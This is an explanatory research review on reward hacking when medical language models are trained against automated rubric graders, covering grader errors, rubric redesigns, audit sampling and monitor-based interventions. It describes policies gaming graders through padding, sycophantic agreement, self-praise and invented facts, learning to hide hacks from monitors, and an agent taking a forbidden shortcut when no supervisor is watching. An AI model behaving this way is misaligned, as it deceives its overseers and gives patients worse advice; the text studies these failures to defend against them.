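Elasky and colleagues did not train any policy on the resulting labels, and a trained policy might learn to write answers whose flaws the critic misses. They also chose tasks with answers a program could check, after an earlier trial on another coding benchmark proved hard to interpret. In that trial, debate appeared to raise the false positive rate to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They traced much of the apparent increase to ambiguous problem descriptions and faulty tests, and an automated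 review later flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. A medical trial would be similarly hard to interpret because physicians disagree over borderline answers.

The medical developer could still run a small trial on the 400 answers she set aside for testing graders. She would compare three sets of verdicts with the physicians' labels: the grader's alone, the critic's alone, and the grader's after reading the critic's objections. She should also read a few dozen of the grader's explanations to see whether it checked those objections or just repeated them.

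## What happened when medical models were trained on automated graders

In 2026 several groups used automated graders to train models to answer medical questions, then had stronger models regrade the results. The training produced hacks and side effects like those in the warfarin example, and the researchers disagree about the cause.

### From a physician's judgement to a reward

A physician can write down in advance what a good answer to each question should contain. She lists the criteria for one question and gives each a number of points. Some criteria describe things the answer should include, such as a warning about bleeding, and others describe things it should avoid, such as a firm diagnosis without an examination. The grader reads an answer and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. A program then calculates

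reward = (points for good features present + points for bad features absent) / total points.

Each rubric can be used to grade any number of answers to its question. Clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* needed 18 minutes per case. At that rate, 300 hours would produce rubrics for 1,000 questions, and the developer could cover her whole run with 100 answers to each question.

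Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used 12,519 medical questions and about a million answers. Physicians would have needed nearly 3,800 hours to write rubrics for that many questions. The researchers took their rubrics from RubricHub, where language models generate the criteria from reference answers, so physicians' judgement influenced the policy only indirectly.

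HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with physician-written criteria. A model's score on these criteria measures rubric coverage, or how much of the list its answers satisfy. HealthBench also has 34 physician-consensus criteria, which practising clinicians wrote under seven themes, including emergency referrals, asking for missing information and expressing uncertainty. They apply to about 3,700 of the conversations and test whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular person. For example, when a parent writes only "My baby has a fever", one consensus criterion requires suitable urgency without alarm and an emergency referral that is easy to find. Another requires the answer to ask for the facts that would make the fever an emergency, or to give advice for each likely situation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the score on these consensus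 criteria appropriateness and uses it to test models trained on other rubrics.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with either a weak or a strong grader and kept everything else the same. To choose the graders, they compared several candidates with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on answers the model gave before this training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, wrongly passed 10.3% and wrongly failed 6.8%. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%.

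The researchers used the panel in place of experts, so they tested it against medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria. The panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.7% to 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for the weak grader and 80.2% for the strong grader. Because the strong grader scored about the same as the panel members, the human labels give little reason to trust the panel over the strong grader when the two disagree. The answers in this test also came from GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained against a grader.

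During training, the researchers checked the policy every 25 steps on 300 test questions. They looked at newly credited criteria, which the grader passed at the current check but had failed at the previous one, and calculated

exploitation rate = points for newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / points for all newly credited criteria.

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 200 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 80 of those points, the rate is 40%. Requiring unanimous rejection makes the estimate conservative.

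In medicine, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. Science questions showed the same pattern, with 63% rising to 75% under the weak grader and 19% to 28% under the strong one. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates under the weak grader rose just as much.

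The weak grader wrongly passed about one criterion in ten at the start, so a developer who had measured only its initial errors would have expected much less trouble. The 65% rate excludes criteria the policy already met, so it is not the share of total reward that was false. It may also exaggerate what the policy was learning late in the run, because sampled answers vary and a criterion can be newly credited by chance. Such cases make up a larger share of new credits once real progress slows.

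Training with the weak grader improved the model at first. The panel's average mark rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's own marks kept rising. HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 marked, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the scores they list give about 19%. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Each result comes from a single training run.

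### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake. They found similar numbers of three kinds of mistake. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a warning about ibuprofen and the signs of bleeding. The answer gives only the warning. |
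| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks the answer to explain that ibuprofen increases bleeding. The answer says only to avoid it. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks about ibuprofen with warfarin. The answer says that some painkillers interact with other medicines. |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. A developer can therefore anticipate these mistakes, for example by splitting any criterion that contains "and".

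Graders also give credit when the required content is missing. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient with a stent who asks how often to come back for check-ups and whether the answer depends on where people live. One criterion requires the model to ask for the patient's location. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it credit. To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that met it, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

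Fan and Yoon then trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, with each of these models as the grader. In both runs, the training reward rose while the scores from three stronger models fell. A physician-written rubric evidently does not help much if the grader fails to check it properly.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model to list possible diagnoses for pathology cases. The model began adding rare diseases to every list and giving vague diagnoses that the grader accepted as matches for many different diseases. The researchers introduced a penalty for diagnoses that contradicted the case, such as a disease the patient's sex ruled out. To catch vagueness, they used the alternatives that doctors had considered and rejected in the original case reports. A diagnosis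 that also matched most of those alternatives earned no credit. This was an efficient use of expert judgement because the doctors had already recorded it.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper sign that a policy has stopped improving, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, the developer does the following:

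1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy assigns to these answers when it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate the same average when it cannot see the rubric.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

If the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative, because the policy is less likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. If the policy learns to exploit the grader instead, the gap stops closing or widens again.

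The method needs the answers written with the rubric to stay good throughout training, and they did. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's average mark for these answers was between 0.75 and 0.83 at every check, while its average for the policy's ordinary answers never exceeded 0.38.

Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's marks, and it was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak grader's own reward could not be used to find that peak, because it was still rising at or near the end of training. The gap requires no expert labels, so a developer with a small budget has good reason to track it. But the practical benefit was small in the weak-grader medical runs. Keeping the version with the highest training reward lost only 0.5 to 1.8 points out of 100 on the panel's marks, compared with at most 0.13 when choosing by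 the gap.

The gap is also measured by the rubric's standard. In the run with the strong grader, it kept narrowing until near the end, although by then the answers had become worse in ways the rubric did not cover.

### A strong grader with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-grader medical run with the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

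| Quality | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. About 90% of the points were for content, disclaimers or style that should be present, and under 9% were for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

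The false claims are largely a side effect, because few of the rubric's points penalised them. A better grader mainly reduces hacks, and it cannot deduct points for something the rubric never mentions. It did help indirectly, since the overall rating fell by about twice as much under the weak grader as under the better one.

These ratings probably show a somewhat larger decline than a neutral reader would find. The models judging without the rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it puts long answers at a disadvantage. On HealthBench questions, where the trained policy's answers grew less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

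### How easy points replace the key decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a larger decline in Qwen3-4B after training on RubricHub's medical rubrics in the usual way, by adding up the points for each criterion. Rubric coverage on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, which most published work would report as a success, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote about four times as much as before. Its answer to the parent of the feverish baby ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria.

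A small example shows how addition encourages this. Suppose a man reports sudden chest pain that spreads to his arm, and the rubric has six criteria worth 30 points:

- tells him to call an ambulance now (10)
- names a heart attack as a possible cause (4)
- tells him to rest while he waits (3)
- lists other possible causes (4)
- describes the tests a hospital would do (4)
- lists risk factors for heart disease (5).

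A short answer that meets only the first three earns 17 points, or 57%. A long answer that leaves out the ambulance but meets the other five earns 20 points, or 67%. The ambulance is worth more than any other item, but an answer can omit it and still score higher by including general information that a language model can easily produce.

Suppose an answer meets all six criteria but also urges him to insist on an angiogram, an invasive test with real risks, even if simpler tests are normal. It still scores 100% because, as with the scans in the earlier example, no criterion penalizes needless tests.

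The researchers looked for these incentives in the real rubrics by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The right-hand columns use the grouped criteria described below.

| Edit | Added up | Same criteria, grouped | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
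| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With ordinary addition, an answer could omit its most important recommendation, mention one more medical term and score more than 6 points higher. A developer can run this test before training, without any expert labels, and should probably do so for every new rubric.

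### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes something that cancels those points whatever else the answer contains.

In the chest-pain example, the first three criteria could form an emergency group worth 17 points, and the other three could form an explanation group worth 13. The emergency group's failure clause could cover instructions that do not begin with calling an ambulance, and the explanation group's could cover needless invasive tests.

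| Answer | Added up | Grouped | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, meets the emergency criteria only | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Long, no ambulance | 67% | 43% | 43% |
| Long, ambulance in the last line | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Long, ambulance first, needless angiogram | 100% | 100% | 57% |

Grouping also changes what each criterion is worth to the policy. Under addition, telling the man to rest always earns 3 of the 30 points, or 10%. In the group it earns

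17/30 × probability of mentioning the ambulance × probability of naming a heart attack,

if the policy meets each criterion independently. Suppose it names a heart attack 90% of the time. If it mentions the ambulance only 10% of the time, advice to rest is worth about 5%. If it mentions the ambulance 90% of the time, the same advice is worth about 46%. The policy therefore gains little from collecting easy points in a group whose key item it usually misses.

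The next table gives the main results for Qwen3-4B. Every trained result is an average of three runs.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
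| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Added up, plus a criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary training lost, and it also improved coverage. It still finished well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still sums scores across groups, so in the chest-pain example a policy that handles the emergency correctly can gain another 43 points by including the whole explanation.

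The elaborate grouping may be unnecessary, because having the grader read the full list and give one overall mark from 1 to 10 worked just as well in medicine and requires no preparation. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, scored 47.6 on appropriateness when trained this way, compared with 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with addition. Shorter answers alone made almost no difference.

A moderate drift penalty helped ProRubric much more than it helped addition. With the same penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while addition reached 27.9 and 27.7. For a medical developer, it is probably worth giving up some coverage to keep most of the original appropriateness.

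The researchers got better results still by fine-tuning the same model to imitate about 26,000 ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and HealthBench coverage matched ProRubric's. Choosing the best of six answers optimizes against the rubric much less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does, which may explain part of the difference. But the imitation-trained model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's hardly changed.

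The damage from addition came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, or about 25,600 answers. That would be the first quarter of the medical developer's run.

Language models, not clinicians, gave all these final scores. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched individual physicians' labels almost as well as other physicians did (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure), although it did worse on complex cases. Physicians often disagree about these criteria, so matching them as well as another physician does is a modest standard. Under addition, appropriateness fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with a model from the same family as the training grader. The direction was the same with all three, but the scores don't reliably measure how much worse a physician would find the answers.

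### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the points. The latter's strongest evidence is an experiment that grouped the existing criteria without rewording them or adding any, which raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Mahmoud and colleagues had only correlations to support their explanation and acknowledged that changes to the rubric still needed direct testing.

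The experiment shows that addition contributes to the loss, but it recovered only about a third of it. Other results in the same paper support the missing-criteria explanation. When the researchers kept addition and included one more criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. With both ProRubric and the extra criterion, it reached 43.1. The researchers do not count the extra criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles what the consensus criteria test. That is a fair reason not to credit the method with the improvement, but the result is still evidence about the cause.

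Giving important criteria more points did not help. In one variant, the researchers tripled the points for critical criteria and removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and appropriateness stayed at 25.3. On science questions, grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so wording matters there too. The two explanations seem compatible, so a developer should add the missing penalties and stop easy points from offsetting them.

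Grouping has a drawback that neither paper tests. A group in which everything must hold is in effect one long compound criterion, and the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting a criterion that was only partly met. In ProRubric, the grader decides whether the whole group holds. With a weak grader, it may be safer to have the grader judge each criterion separately and a program award the group's points only if all of them are met.

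### Requiring evidence and revising the rubric

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, is meant to keep the grader from giving credit for missing content. For each criterion, the grader gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The answer earns the lowest of the three. The stent answer might get 0.9 for satisfaction, 0.1 for content and 0.8 for support, and would earn 0.1.

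The rubric also changes during training. After each stage, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails, and a language model proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts the new wording only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a reference panel on separate answers and the wording passes a further check that the requirement has not changed.

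MetaRubric beat ordinary training by 2.5 to 3.2 points across three small models on the accuracy score for HealthBench's hardest conversations. Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary training and 13.0 with MetaRubric, but it reached 13.3 with another training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, without MetaRubric's changes. On PubMedQA, a test with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary training by 6 to 20 points but the best alternative algorithm by only 0.2 to 1.8.

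Most of the benefit seems to have come from revising the rubric. When Fan and Yoon kept the evidence checks but froze the criteria and weights, the Qwen3-4B score fell to about 9.9, below the score from ordinary training. Training a new model on the final rubric from the start gave only 9.0, which suggests that the revisions were tailored to the mistakes the policy was making at the time. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

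### Rubrics that several models agree on

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to improve machine-written rubrics before training began. Three models from different companies each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a question, and a fourth model kept only those that all three had proposed. Each final rubric contained up to ten of these criteria, plus two general ones on factual correctness and suitability.

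They also changed the scoring. A criterion earns 1 if the answer gets it right, 0 if the answer omits it and −1 if the answer gets it wrong. Suppose one answer gets two criteria right and one wrong, while another gets one right and omits two. Under yes-or-no scoring, the first earns 2/3 and the second 1/3. Under the new scoring both earn 1/3, so the policy gains nothing by guessing at an extra criterion if it is as likely to be wrong as right. But because the points are summed, a correct detail can still cancel a dangerous mistake.

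The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench's hardest conversations. Each row adds a change to the one above it.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.3 |
| Criteria from one model | 23.6 to 26.0 |
| Criteria that all three models proposed | 32.7 |
| Scoring right, missing and wrong separately | 36.4 |
| Comparing answers in pairs when all eight tie | 39.0 |

The gain from consensus criteria is large, but the value of the final change is much less certain. That change affected only 90 of about 15,500 groups of answers, yet scores on a separate test of instruction-following rose by 30 points between the last two rows. So few groups are unlikely to have caused such a large improvement. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so variation between runs may account for much of it. Even with the change, the final model scored lower than the untrained one on instruction-following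 (74.7 against 87.3) and PubMedQA (71.8 against 76.4).

The HealthBench score in this table measures rubric coverage, which also rose in the runs where appropriateness collapsed. Zhu and colleagues did not report scores on the consensus criteria. Their final model wrote the shortest answers of the versions they compared, which is encouraging, but short answers can still miss the key decision.

Two medical experts did assess the rubrics themselves, without knowing how the researchers had made them. On 17 questions, both judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% for criteria from a single model. But the experts rated only the criteria that remained, so the study could not show what the rubrics had lost. If only one of the three models had included a warning against aspirin, the method would have discarded that criterion. A developer could have physicians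 read the discarded criteria and restore the important ones, which should take much less time than writing every rubric from scratch.

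## Checking a training run for hacks and side effects

None of the rubric changes in the medical studies prevented every hack and side effect, so physicians still have to read some of the policy's answers during training. After her pilot, the developer set aside about 1,100 physician labels for these audits. Finding a fault is easier than measuring the grader's average error, because a physician only has to see one example of the fault and recognise it.

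### How many answers to check

If a fraction *f* of answers has a particular fault and a physician checks *n* answers at random, the chance that none of those *n* has the fault is (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Where the physician looks | Share of answers with the fault | Checks | Physician time | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1% | 100 | 10 hours | 37% |
| All answers | 1% | 300 | 30 hours | 5% |
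| Top-scoring twentieth | 20% | 20 | 2 hours | 1% |

The bottom row applies to a hack that the grader gives high scores. If 1,000 of 100,000 answers contain the hack and all of them score in the top 5,000, they make up 20% of that group. Reading answers from that group for two hours is more likely to reveal the hack than checking random answers for 30 hours.

As a rule of thumb, if a fault appears in a fraction *f* of answers, 3/*f* random checks give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 300 random checks find nothing, the fault could still be present in up to about 1% of answers. Both figures assume that the physician always notices the fault when it is there. If she notices it only half the time, there is a 22% chance that 300 checks will miss a fault present in 1% of answers.

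The developer should pick top-scoring answers by how much each one outscores the other answers to the same question. Many training algorithms reinforce answers based on that difference, and ranking by raw score could fill the sample with answers to easy questions.

### Why high-scoring answers are not enough

Side effects of training don't always appear in the highest-scoring answers. In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, padded answers outscored those with needless scans. At *b* = 5, 20% of answers were padded and 7% had needless scans. The top-scoring 5% would therefore all be padded, and a physician who checked only these would never see a needless scan. If she checked 40 answers at random, she would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

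It also helps to read some low-scoring answers. If the grader marks down a short, correct answer because it omits a disclaimer, training will make such answers rarer, and reviewers who read only high-scoring answers will miss this.

### A daily review of 50 dialogues

*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients and reach a diagnosis. A second model of the same size graded each turn on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy. During training, the researchers read about 50 high-reward dialogues a day. Early on, they found the model repeating sympathetic statements, which earned empathy points but gave the patient little information.

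They responded by adjusting the weights and a veto rule, under which a negative mark for safety, reasoning or accuracy replaces the whole reward for that turn with a penalty. They report that later reviews confirmed the changes had worked. In a version trained without the veto, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 1.8%, although those figures came from the training grader. In a separate test on 40 cases, the grader's rankings correlated at only about 0.24 with those of two physicians, which is a good reason to have people read the dialogues too. The team also sampled low-reward dialogues to check the grader's marks.

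If a hack occurs in 5% of high-reward dialogues, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including it. Lai and colleagues do not say whether the daily reviewers were physicians. Reviewers need medical knowledge to object to aspirin, though not to spot repeated sympathy. If physicians did the reading at six minutes per answer, 50 answers a day would take five hours and use up the developer's 1,100 labels in 22 days.

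### Showing the expert what the model did

If an assistant only writes one reply, the physician can judge that reply, but an assistant that can also order tests or edit a patient's record might do something harmful and then write an excellent final message.

The harm can also be an omission. In one *Doctor-R1* dialogue, a patient with a month of bronchitis mentioned taking over-the-counter medicines. The model asked sensible follow-up questions, and the grader gave them 4 out of 5 for medical accuracy. But the model did not ask which medicines the patient was taking, so the grader gave the turn a negative safety mark. A physician who saw only the final diagnosis could not have noticed the omission.

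When the assistant takes actions, the physician therefore needs a list of them in order, with the information the assistant had at each point and what each action changed. She also needs to see the later consequences, because a needless scan may look harmless when the assistant orders it but lead to a biopsy after an ambiguous shadow appears on the image. If the patients are simulated, the developer can run the simulation forward and show her the outcome.

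If reading all this takes half an hour per case, the time set aside for 1,100 short checks would cover only 220 cases. A random sample of 220 would miss a fault that affects 1% of cases 11% of the time.

### Detecting a hack from the training logs

Some hacks are hard to see in a single answer; a sentence of self-praise, for example, may look like a quirk until someone compares answers from early and late in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for tools that make this comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric grader and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers recorded the ordinary score and the bonus separately, so they could tell when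 the policy began to optimize for the bonus.

They tried each feature on general instructions and on HealthBench questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model with ordinary training scored 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1.

Several detectors then received the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but were not told about the bonus. The best was an agent that could search the logs and run calculations. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began. The fixed monitor in the table judged each step separately.

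| Training run | Step at which the hack took hold | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Health, blessings | 68 | 75 | missed |

The agent found all six hacks and dated them with an average error of 20 steps. The fixed monitor missed all three hacks on health questions, as did a version that also had access to the scores. General-purpose coding agents found all six hacks too, but dated them less accurately.

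These results are encouraging for the medical developer, because such an agent needs no physician time. But all six runs in the comparison contained a hack, so we can't use it to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. The hacks were also stylistic, which makes them easy for a language model to recognise. If the starting model already caused a harm and kept causing it at the same rate, the agent would have no change to find.

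Checking quickly matters because hacks can spread fast. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after it took hold. The exception was the run with the fixed format, which the small model had difficulty producing.

### Predicting when a hack will take over

Wang and colleagues also looked for early signs of which hacks would appear first. From the first 60 steps, they calculated an odds ratio for each feature: the odds that a successful answer contained it divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On general instructions, the ratio was 1.09 for particular words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and the hacks appeared in that order. This is probably because training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. Six runs are few, but if so, padding may be a particular danger in medicine, where thorough answers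 are often both longer and better.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict a hack's arrival before the main run begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's outputs are hacks. Their simulator ignores the model's billions of parameters and tracks three probabilities for each training question: that the model answers correctly, that it hacks, and that it does something else. At each simulated step, it does the following:

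1. Choose the questions that the planned run would use at that step.
2. Draw outcomes for each question from its current probabilities.
3. Compare the rewards within each question, as the real training algorithm would.
4. Update the probabilities for every question, since learning to hack one question can make hacking more likely on others.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight different set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The task was programming, with a loophole that let the model write its own tests. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the eight set-ups correlated with the true order at 0.85. Running each set-up five times and using those results as the forecast gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varied a lot between identical runs.

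The forecasts also helped with planning. Deng and colleagues designed several orders for the training questions and used the simulator to select four, which delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. Hacking began earlier when easy questions came first, perhaps because this left a block of hard questions on which honest answers rarely succeeded. It also began earlier when the policy generated more answers per question, since this gave it more chances to find the hack. The starting model's hacking rate alone did not predict onset well.

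The simulator can forecast only hacks that a detector already recognises. In these programming tasks, software could label millions of outputs. A medical developer could use the method to forecast padding once an audit had identified it, but the method would not forecast a hack that nobody had described.

### Letting a monitor change the reward

Once a developer can recognise hacks automatically, a monitor can be used to reduce their reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes doing this at scale. Its developers first used agents to search the training environments for loopholes, and repaired the ones they found. They also audited records of the policy's behaviour throughout training. When their grader confirmed a hack, they set its reward to zero and recalculated the comparison with the other attempts at the same task.

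Recalculating the average after setting a hack's score to zero changes which attempts training reinforces. Suppose a hack scores 0.9 and three honest attempts score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so training reinforces only the hack. With the hack at zero, the average falls to 0.375, and training reinforces all three honest attempts because they score above it.

The developers report that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. This figure excludes any hacks the grader failed to confirm.

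In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors in settings where they knew which outputs were hacks. In their medical task, each patient suggests a diagnosis, and half of these suggestions are wrong. The policy gets a reward of 1 for matching a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. The policy is supposed to answer correctly, but Qwen3-4B learned to agree with patients.

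The average rewards help explain this. A policy that always agrees with the suggestions earns 1 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75. A policy that ignores them has to be right about three-quarters of the time to earn as much. Easier questions make honest answering more competitive, and they reduced hacking in Wong and colleagues' programming task. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy ones. This is compatible with the *SimHack* result about question order, because Wong and colleagues made the whole set easier instead of saving the hard problems for the end.

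The researchers used two kinds of monitor, a probe that reads the policy's internal activity and a judge, which is a language model that reads the output. In the medical task, a simple probe did not reduce wrongful agreement, and a simple judge reduced it somewhat. The researchers then made both monitors more sensitive, used easier questions, replaced the judge with a stronger one, and used the probe to remove suspect answers from training instead of penalising them. Compared with training without a monitor, wrongful agreement fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to about the level of training with no loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

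The same changes did not always work. When the task was to write biographies and the hack was to invent facts, the improved judge almost eliminated the hack, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe detected 68% of hacks in its own training data and about 30% of those that emerged during the run.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. In the programming task, an artificial monitor that was right 70% of the time and erred at random did at least as well as realistic monitors with equal or higher accuracy. A policy learns to exploit a monitor's consistent errors, as it does a grader's. Penalising a policy when the monitor flags its output can therefore teach the policy to hide a hack instead of abandoning it.

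A developer also cannot rely on a second automated judge to reveal the problem. Training against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Physicians still need to read some answers that no monitor has flagged.

It is safer to use an imperfect monitor to help physicians choose which answers to check. Suppose 1% of answers are hacks, and the monitor flags 60% of the hacks and 5% of the other answers. About 11% of flagged answers are then hacks, so checking 27 flagged answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one hack. Random checking would take 300 answers to reach the same chance. If the monitor's flags never affect the reward directly, the policy has much less incentive to avoid them.

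### Does a sparse but reliable signal encourage openness?

Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that a sparse but reliable true reward would give an agent reason to be open. Absent Supervisor, a simple environment that Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows one way this can fail. An agent has to reach a goal, and the shortest path crosses a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in half the episodes and punishes the agent for crossing. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, but the designer wants it to avoid the square either way.

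Suppose the shortcut saves 2 points and the punishment is 30.

- If the agent cannot tell whether anyone is watching, crossing costs it 15 points on average, so it takes the long way.
- If it can tell, it takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent.
- If it cannot tell but the supervisor watches only 3% of episodes, crossing costs 0.9 points on average, so it always takes the shortcut.

Hiding the checks is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient. Dividing each correction by the probability of a check, as described earlier for individual rewards, would raise the punishment to 1,000. The agent would then again lose an average of 30 points by crossing, so it would take the long way.

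Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used this environment to test a different solution. They first trained an agent with the supervisor always present, so that it learned to predict punishment on the forbidden square. In the full environment, an ordinary learning algorithm then learned to exploit the supervisor's absence. Their method screens each surprising experience before the agent learns from it:

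1. Compare the reward the agent received with the reward it predicted. If they nearly match, accept the experience.
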